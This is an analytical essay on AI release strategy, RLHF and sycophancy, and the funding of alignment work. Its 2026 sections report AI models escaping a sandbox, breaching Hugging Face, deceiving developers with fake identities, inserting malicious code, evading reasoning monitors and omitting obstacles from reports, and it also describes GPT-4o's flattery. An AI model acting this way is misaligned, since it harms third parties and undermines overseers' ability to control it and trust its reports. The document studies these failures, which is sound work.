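OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger versions of GPT-2 for research on misuse, detection and bias. Its standard agreement required them to show it papers 30 days before submitting them for publication, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. Either side could end the arrangement with a month's notice. This let outsiders study a model they couldn't otherwise have used, but it also gave them a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors can report unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

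Holding a model back also helps only until someone else publishes a similar one. Students at Brown University did so in August 2019, partly to show that it was feasible, so OpenAI's nine-month delay kept this sort of capability from the public for about six months. Leaks can shorten a delay much further. In 2022, Stability AI began releasing Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by letting people use it on hosted computers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the release began.

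Nobody can show that the delay prevented any harm, because OpenAI found little misuse at any stage. The detectors, credibility studies and monitoring were still safety work by any ordinary definition, since their purpose was to reduce harm from language models. It is less clear that the releases themselves were safety work, because the precaution in 2019 was to delay them and do research in the meantime.

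### The case for iterative deployment

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI gave release itself a much larger role. The title refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. The company restated the argument in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Taken together, the two statements argue as follows:

1. AI becomes more capable through a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, without a sudden leap to AGI.
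2. Theory and laboratory tests cannot reveal every way in which a system will fail or people will misuse it. Some problems appear only in real use.
3. While the systems are fairly weak, these problems do limited harm and developers can correct them.
4. Much of what developers learn from one system applies to the next.
5. The public, businesses and governments also adapt gradually, and can write rules while the stakes are low.

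On this view, releasing each system makes the next one safer. OpenAI contrasted this with its earlier belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. If it did, developers would learn little from ordinary products and could only practise for its arrival by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. The company compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, since people saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depending on whether they expected sudden or gradual progress.

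But the argument needs more than gradual progress. Its third step requires that the released systems are limited, and its fourth requires that the lessons from them still apply to later systems. OpenAI cautioned that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. The steps also leave open how long a developer should spend learning from one system before building the next.

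### The dispute over GPT-2

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, and said it had been more cautious than the model's apparent power required. Miles Brundage, the second-named author of the 2019 report, had left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment, and that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

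The 2019 report supports him. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the delay to concerns such as disinformation and spam, which don't depend on a sudden jump in progress. They also described using findings from smaller versions to guide decisions about larger ones.

Brundage was more worried about what the revised history implied for later models. He thought it made caution look alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he considered that a dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have been sure of this in February 2019, before anyone had studied how people would use it. If the staged release was an overreaction, developers should release models by default and wait for problems, but if it was iterative deployment done properly, they should pause between stages.

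### Time to adapt

Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015, argued for pausing between releases in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted to it and alignment researchers had learned all they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Alexander thought that nobody had even partially adapted to any of them, and that OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not do years of research in secret and then release everything at once.

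Waiting for full adaptation is a very demanding standard, since people are still adapting to the internet. But a weaker version of the objection still holds. The more the argument for step-by-step release relies on learning, the more it matters whether anyone has had time to learn, and a few months is hardly enough to run a careful study, let alone pass a law in response.

Alexander tried to reconstruct why a company that believed in gradual adaptation might still hurry. One possible reason is competition. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can use this lead only once, by slowing down for two years to work on safety. Researchers learn more from a nearly dangerous system than from a chatbot, so the careful developers should race until shortly before dangerous systems appear, then slow down.

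He doubted that the lead would last long enough to be useful. Within months of OpenAI releasing its language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small companies soon matched OpenAI's image generator. The plan also requires a company to stop racing when its products are most valuable. Acceleration was also meant to give researchers stronger models to learn from, but the alignment researchers he spoke to said that existing models already kept them busy. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

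### ChatGPT and investment

A product can speed up AI development by attracting money and rivals, and ChatGPT seems to have attracted both. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. That month Microsoft announced it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI, and in February Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard.

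Alexander illustrated the harm of faster progress with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Its forecast for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The shift also doesn't measure how much OpenAI sped up progress, because a release can change a forecast either by causing faster progress or by revealing progress that had already happened. A forecaster who underestimated language models until trying ChatGPT would predict an earlier date even if the release had no effect on research.

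Newspapers reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that Microsoft was negotiating a further investment in OpenAI, so ChatGPT can't have been the whole cause of that investment. Google also had its own language models and might have released one before long. Still, it is hard to believe that a product with so many users didn't influence investors and rivals. The release probably sped up the field, though nobody has measured by how much.

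It also drew public attention to the risks. In 2023 many prominent researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Politicians who had never used a language model would have had little reason to attend. This is the best evidence for the argument's fifth step, but most of the attention came from a single dramatic release, and later models may not each bring as much.

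### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused potential that developers could quickly turn into new capabilities. According to the overhang argument, holding back now leads to a larger jump later, and people cope better with several small steps than with one large one.

If a developer keeps training stronger models without releasing them, the public might one day face several years of progress at once. This is a good reason not to work in secret, but it doesn't justify hurrying, because a company can also avoid the sudden jump by training new models more slowly and releasing each one when it is ready.

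The other version, which Alexander set out as a possible reason for OpenAI's haste, concerns research and hardware. If people do a lot of AI research now, they will find most of the easy ways to use computers more efficiently, and further progress will have to wait for bigger computers. These are expensive and easy to notice, so the last stretch to superintelligence would be slow. But if people do little research now, an AI somewhat cleverer than a human might find the many remaining easy improvements itself and improve very fast without new hardware.

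The argument could justify publishing methods that make better use of existing computers, but it is a much weaker justification for releasing a popular product. ChatGPT gave companies a reason to buy more chips, and those chips let later developers train larger models. A release can therefore increase the hardware overhang while reducing the research overhang.

Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, made a related argument in July 2023. He said that sharing information about language models' capabilities, such as test tasks, scores and descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, reduces risk on balance, even though it may attract more investment. The center's evaluation team was measuring whether models could act on their own for long periods, and he wanted it to publish more. Regulators, rival companies and the public can't prepare for the next systems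 if they don't know how capable existing ones are.

Critics could answer that investors use impressive results to decide where to put their money, and Christiano accepted that risk. But his case is narrower than OpenAI's, because a laboratory can publish a model's test results without letting anyone use the model, just as OpenAI published sample texts from versions of GPT-2 it was withholding.

### A break-even calculation

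Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that dangerous systems will arrive in 60 months, and that people need 72 months to prepare for them. That leaves 12 months of exposure. Releasing a chatbot brings the dangerous systems forward by *a* months. It also teaches people things that would otherwise have taken them *p* months to learn, but only a fraction *f* of this applies to the dangerous systems. The exposure then lasts

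12 + *a* − *fp* months.

The release breaks even when *f* = *a*/*p*. If it adds two months of exposure and yields five months' worth of lessons, at least 40 percent of those lessons must carry over for it to break even. Exposure falls to 11.5 months if half of them carry over and rises to 13 if only a fifth do.

If the overhang argument is right, fewer of the lessons have to carry over. Suppose going faster now slows later progress enough to return a fraction *b* of the lost time. The net loss is then (1 − *b*)*a*. If half the lost time comes back, the two-month loss shrinks to one month, and only 20 percent of the lessons have to carry over.

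Both *a* and *p* include only effects that would not have happened anyway. If a rival was about to release a similar chatbot, *a* is close to zero, but so is *p*, because people would have learned the same things from the rival's chatbot. *p* also excludes lessons the developer could have learned by testing the model privately. Both *a* and *p* were probably high for the first widely used chatbot, while people learn less from a slightly better version released six months later.

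Even when a release does more good than harm, the case for funding it from a safety budget is weak. OpenAI had commercial reasons to release ChatGPT and would have done so without that funding. A donor who wanted to increase preparation could instead pay people to study the model after its release, which would raise *p* without raising *a*.

### GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI was releasing models that no longer counted as limited. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that in July two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, gained access to the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

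In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named both as reasons for concern. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI explained that the risks of developing and testing a model internally grow as the model becomes more capable. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, which reflects the same concern, requires the company to reduce the risks of a model at the lower "High" level sufficiently before release. For a "Critical" model, OpenAI must also do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

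OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Some cybersecurity customers got access that day and other paying customers got it later, except those on the cheapest plan, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Users of the free version got no access either. OpenAI built the model to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to Engadget in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

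OpenAI also staged this release, but by customer group and kind of task rather than by model size, as with GPT-2 in 2019. It could not take back GPT-2's weights once it had published them. In 2026 it kept the weights, so it could still tighten the restrictions. This approach makes mistakes easier to correct, but it gives the public a less useful product and leaves outsiders more dependent on the company.

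Before the launch, OpenAI had built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to find out whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards of the finished product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model never did. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported very different results from its own simulations. According to the summary in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, created fake identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into shared software projects.

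Both results can be correct because the tests put the model in different situations, but they show that a perfect score on one test proves little. The institute's findings are hard to interpret, since the model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for such tests, still found the findings concerning because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

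### The shelved model and its successor

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Eight days after the incident, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra.

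Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell slightly short of the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. She explained that a model that gives up less easily at an obstacle is less "lazy" but also more likely to get around the obstacle in a way that nobody permitted. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but Jackson adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

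This was a real and costly safety measure. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to drop the product just before a developer conference. Jackson thought that the decision was right but that no private company should be making it. OpenAI had a strong incentive to decide the other way, and competitors further behind had an even stronger one. He wanted governments to assess such models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

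According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, having resumed training only after cutting off its models' internet access. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement, promoted better slides and spreadsheets and a 20 percent price cut. OpenAI reported its safety tests in *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings the blogger thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released publicly at the High level for "AI Self-Improvement", its category for the ability to speed up AI research. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its written reasoning.

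It was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra and not the shelved model, it doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the original problem. But waiting two months did not produce a model that was better than GPT-6 Astra on every measure of honesty.

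### What public release can still teach

The case for iterative deployment depends on developers learning about serious problems from users after release. The worst incidents of 2026 happened inside OpenAI during training and testing, so restricting what customers could do would not have prevented them. Studying how customers used earlier models might not have predicted them either, because asking a model for help with a spreadsheet does not put it in the same position as testing its ability to break into computers.

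Developers still learn some things from release that they can't learn from private tests. Millions of people will try tasks that no tester thought of, and some will work hard to get around a model's refusals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it remained uncertain how a new model would behave once released. Real use also becomes more valuable as evidence as models get better at recognising tests. Developers can observe some real use before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which the company's own employees use a model for practical work. They are fewer and less varied than the public, but the company can monitor their use more closely and stop it more quickly.

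OpenAI learned its main lessons from the Hugging Face breach without releasing the models involved. The same document says the company no longer relies on isolated test environments alone and now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Because OpenAI published these measures, other developers could adopt them. Disclosure was less reliable in another case. Jackson reports that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed medical data held by the Australian government.

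The incidents also partly test Alexander's suggestion that a frightening but survivable accident might prompt people to act in time. After the Hugging Face breach, more than 100 organisations signed a letter calling for a coordinated response to AI-related cyber risks, Alabama opened an investigation and OpenAI slowed its own work. But CBS News reported that President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". The alarm had some effect, but it came from an internal test that became public, so it gives little support to releasing models.

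By late November, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies might never release some of their new models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says that these models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. The staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training stronger ones. Neither company had announced such a decision, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

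If the companies keep training such models without releasing them, the gap between what exists and what the public has seen will grow, which is the risk described in the overhang argument. Releasing them would close the gap, but it would also give many more people access to systems that their own developers struggle to control. Christiano's narrower proposal is more useful here. Companies could publish capability measurements and report incidents promptly while keeping the models restricted, so that governments would know what to prepare for before the next release.

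## Training models on human feedback

OpenAI built ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that its alignment researchers had spent years developing. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer. This corrects a real alignment problem and also makes language models much easier to sell, so one experiment can be both safety research and product development.

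### How the method works

After its initial training, a language model continues a text in a likely way, which often isn't what the user wanted. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asked GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue. Nobody can write a formula for a good explanation, but most people can tell which of two explanations is better, and RLHF relies on that ability.

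*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 in three stages. First, people wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Next, people ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

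The reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. When people prefer a winning answer w to a losing answer l, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person will choose the first answer. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs of answers. They averaged the loss over all the pairs.

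Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Answer A praises the plan and answer B points out its main flaw. The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 percent of raters will choose A. If a rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. This less expected choice affects the scores about 2.7 times as strongly as a choice of A would.

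In the last stage, the language model learns to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have done so after the imitation stage. The β term penalizes the model for drifting too far from how it behaved after that stage. The reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, so without the penalty the language model could produce strange texts that score well but that no person would like. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text z from its first training. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called such a decline in performance an "alignment tax" and worried that a high one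 would tempt developers to leave their models unaligned.

A small β can make the model give an answer much more often than raters would choose it. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers to the question about the business plan, that the model initially gives them equally often, and that γ is zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a formula for the ideal result of such training that makes the odds of A against B e^(1/β) to 1. If β is 1, the model gives A, the praise, 73 percent of the time, exactly as often as raters would choose it. If β is 0.5, it gives A 88 percent of the time, and if β is 0.2, over 99 percent, even though more than a quarter of raters prefer B.

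### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train their InstructGPT models, using a screening test that partly measured how well people recognised harmful text. The contractors wrote answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for about 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human answers or rankings. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and over 96 percent of the material was in English. The team trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It then asked contractors to compare how the models answered prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training.

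The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 first received examples of how to follow instructions. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences. InstructGPT had therefore not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it, though both groups came from the same agencies and followed OpenAI's idea of a good answer.

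Training a model to give answers people prefer doesn't always make it more truthful or safer. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what the user supplied, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT also wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, about the same amount when it didn't, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text. This obedience makes a model more dangerous when its user intends harm, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it was perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

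The commercial value was obvious. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power of GPT-3 for each word it writes, so a company can offer it to many more people for the same money. The final training of the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective at the time than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of tasks OpenAI's customers had. That is a commercial argument as well as a safety one. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who built products on its models, and credited its alignment research in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

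Useful small models might be low-risk substitutes for large ones, but RLHF also improved the largest version, which made the next, larger model a better investment.

### How much did it speed up AI?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He and his colleagues first used the method on harmless systems that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. At the time, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the harder problem of what to do when people can't judge an AI's actions correctly. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers would move on to that problem. Some proposed solutions, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build directly on RLHF.

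Christiano's critics argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF had mattered little to profits so far, that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF themselves once they needed it. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, with slower progress at first and more abrupt progress later.

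In a footnote added later, he guessed "wildly" that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The guess covers his own work, including early work on training language models, so it isn't an estimate of RLHF's overall effect.

Oliver Habryka, replying on the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano first called the figure unreasonable, but accepted it as plausible once Habryka explained that he was counting all 2023 investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion.

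Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up AGI. Christiano calculated that 2 to 5 percent more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and he put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka put the whole effect at 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between Google and Microsoft much faster. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figures imply that it brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. All of these estimates are guesses by well-informed people.

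Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka was about whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He compared an OpenAI model that learned from highly rated answers with a later one trained with RLHF, and considered the difference modest. Habryka replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed was trained without RLHF, behaved too badly to be commercially viable. Another commenter noted that the chatbot repeated itself a lot, which older models without RLHF did not do, and suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Habryka was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT needed RLHF.

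One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does more to prevent terrible ones. If that is right, it would considerably strengthen Habryka's case, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot under its own name worries most about the terrible answers. A comparison of typical answers would therefore understate RLHF's value to the industry.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and otherwise did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that it matters a lot whether something happens sooner or in a different way, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right, but developing RLHF earlier also meant earlier profits from it. The early start was worthwhile only if safety researchers used the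 extra time well.

Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he conceded that he had underestimated the required model size by a factor of about 100. Most of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF did not work well until stronger models arrived, so researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that worked on small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

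### When people prefer flattery

RLHF can also cause harm directly, because a reward model learns what raters like, and people often like to hear that they are right. A model trained this way may tell people what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some were asking it for deeply personal advice.

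Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It later called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch.

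The trial with users was a poor check because, like the training, it measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. Some of Christiano's critics had similarly warned that RLHF removes faults people can see and leaves those that look good. But the main reward signal had been limiting the flattery, so the episode is stronger evidence against a particular choice of feedback than against rewards in general.

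Shapira and colleagues investigated how common this bias is. For factual questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

They also had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common when the reward model favored agreement and rarer when it favored correction. Training against a reward model strengthens whatever preference the reward model has, as in the example of the business plan. They proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They showed mathematically that a penalty of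 the right size stops the increase in agreement with the least change to the model, but they did not test it. The penalty also requires software that reliably detects agreement.

They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since people with a mistaken belief will tend to favor answers that agree with it. Users do this when they click a thumbs-up button. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT were mostly ranking answers to prompts other people had written.

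Models can also become sycophantic before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open-weight models at successive stages of training. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a remark such as "I think the answer is B". Even models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards the suggested answer, and they shifted further when the opinion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. These models must have learned to do this from ordinary text.

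The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered correctly. If the user only expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training changed its answer more often. If the user named a wrong alternative, the versions with further training switched to it 61 to 100 percent of the time. But this tendency was already present after the imitation stage, before preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one family of models and increased it in another.

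Shapira and colleagues' theory is consistent with both outcomes, since it predicts an increase only where agreement earns a higher reward. Yao and colleagues' experiments are also limited, because most of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and they picked a letter without reasoning first. Still, the results make it hard to blame RLHF for all the flattery in finished products, or to assume that a developer could avoid flattery by relying on imitation alone.

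### Aim, effect or use

Ouyang and colleagues distinguished their work from product development by its aim. In a footnote, they acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but said those companies want a model that does well at their own task, whereas OpenAI's team wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. Aims have some value as evidence, because researchers who care about alignment are more likely to go on to the harder problems, as Christiano did. But InstructGPT's training served both aims, and a donor cannot tell from good intentions whether a project will make differential progress.

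How people later use a method is a poor basis for labeling the original research, but a better one for labeling a particular application. The 2017 robot and Atari experiments are still safety research, even though OpenAI used the method in 2025 to reward a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings. Training ChatGPT on those ratings to make it more popular is product development, regardless of who invented the technique.

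Whether a project counts as safety work should depend on the effect people could reasonably expect when they chose it, compared with what would have happened without it. By that standard, early work on RLHF has a fair claim to be safety research. Few people thought it practical, companies did not yet need it, and it could plausibly lead to progress on harder alignment problems, though that took longer than Christiano expected. InstructGPT also reduced some harms, but donors had much less reason to fund it from a safety budget, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to pay for it.

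Christiano himself rejected the idea that improving RLHF is automatically alignment work, and asked for an argument that each project addresses an important failure. That argument is easier to make for research on sycophancy than for most such work. Sycophancy can get worse as developers train harder on what people like, and it would be most dangerous in a system whose mistakes people cannot spot. Companies also have a weaker incentive to fix it, at least until users complain, since the people who first tried the flattering GPT-4o seemed to like it.

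## Elicit, a research assistant funded as alignment work

Ought, a small non-profit laboratory, wanted AI systems whose reasoning people could check step by step. The flattering version of GPT-4o, by contrast, learned which answers people liked without anyone having to approve how it reached them. Donors who worried about advanced AI began funding Ought in 2018, and it ended up making Elicit, a tool that finds and summarises scientific papers. Elicit is far too limited to cause a catastrophe, and many researchers want such a tool, but it is less obvious why a literature-search product should get money set aside for AI safety.

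### From experiments with people to a product

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought to use machine learning to help people think. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, he believed that people would eventually use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions. He planned to begin with concepts and prototypes and move to practical applications if the research went well.

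Ought studied "factored cognition", which means dividing a hard problem into small tasks that different people or machines can do separately. Almost anyone could check whether one paragraph supports one claim, even though nobody could check a whole forecast that drew on a hundred thousand documents. If enough of these small tasks can be combined into a good answer, people can supervise work too complex for them to judge as a whole.

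Language models could not yet do the small tasks well, so Ought mostly gave those tasks to people. It was still working mainly with human experts when it announced $3.8 million in new donations and called itself a "research-product hybrid" (Ought, 2020). According to Ought's *Updates*, it next took up forecasting by human judgement, and then built Elicit. By the end of 2021, Elicit could broadly review the published studies on a question, using language models for the small tasks.

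### What the donors paid for

Open Philanthropy gave four reasons for its first grant to Ought. It considered research on deliberation and "amplification" (combining many limited contributions into a better judgement than any one contributor could make) important and neglected. It trusted its technical adviser Paul Christiano, who was excited about Ought. It thought Stuhlmüller would change his plans if they went wrong, and it had seen minor signs that Ought was well run. To decide on renewal, its investigator would look mainly for impressive research progress.

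Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to Ought, citing the relevance of factored cognition to alignment (Good Ventures, *Ought — General Support (2019)*; Open Philanthropy, *Ought — General Support (2020)*). The Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a smaller donor, liked Ought's attempt to put alignment ideas into real applications. It also wanted Ought to rely less on the two sources that provided almost all its money.

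The FTX Future Fund (2022) made the largest grant, which was for building Elicit. It said the work contributed to research on reducing alignment risk by supervising how AI systems reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists another $358,000 recommended for Ought, in a round for the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) lists a grant of the same size, probably the same money, and mentions both Elicit and Ought's advocacy for supervising reasoning.

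| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | Research on deliberation and amplification |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Applying alignment ideas |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Research on factored cognition |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | Research on factored cognition |
| Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $542,000 | General support |
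| June 2022 (announced) | FTX Future Fund | $5,000,000 | Building Elicit |
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $358,000 | General support |

Christiano also gave $900,000 of his own money in the 2020 round. That and some smaller gifts bring the total to a little over $10 million, almost half of it a $5 million grant from the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was behind it, collapsed, but the EA Forum's entry on Ought lists the grant as received by that July. So the early donors mostly funded research that might lead to a product, while the FTX Future Fund, the largest donor, funded the product itself.

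### Supervising steps instead of results

In its plans for 2022 and after, Ought distinguished two ways of building an AI system. In an outcome-based system, developers score the final result and adjust the whole system to raise the score, regardless of how the system produces the result. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. Systems can fall anywhere between the two.

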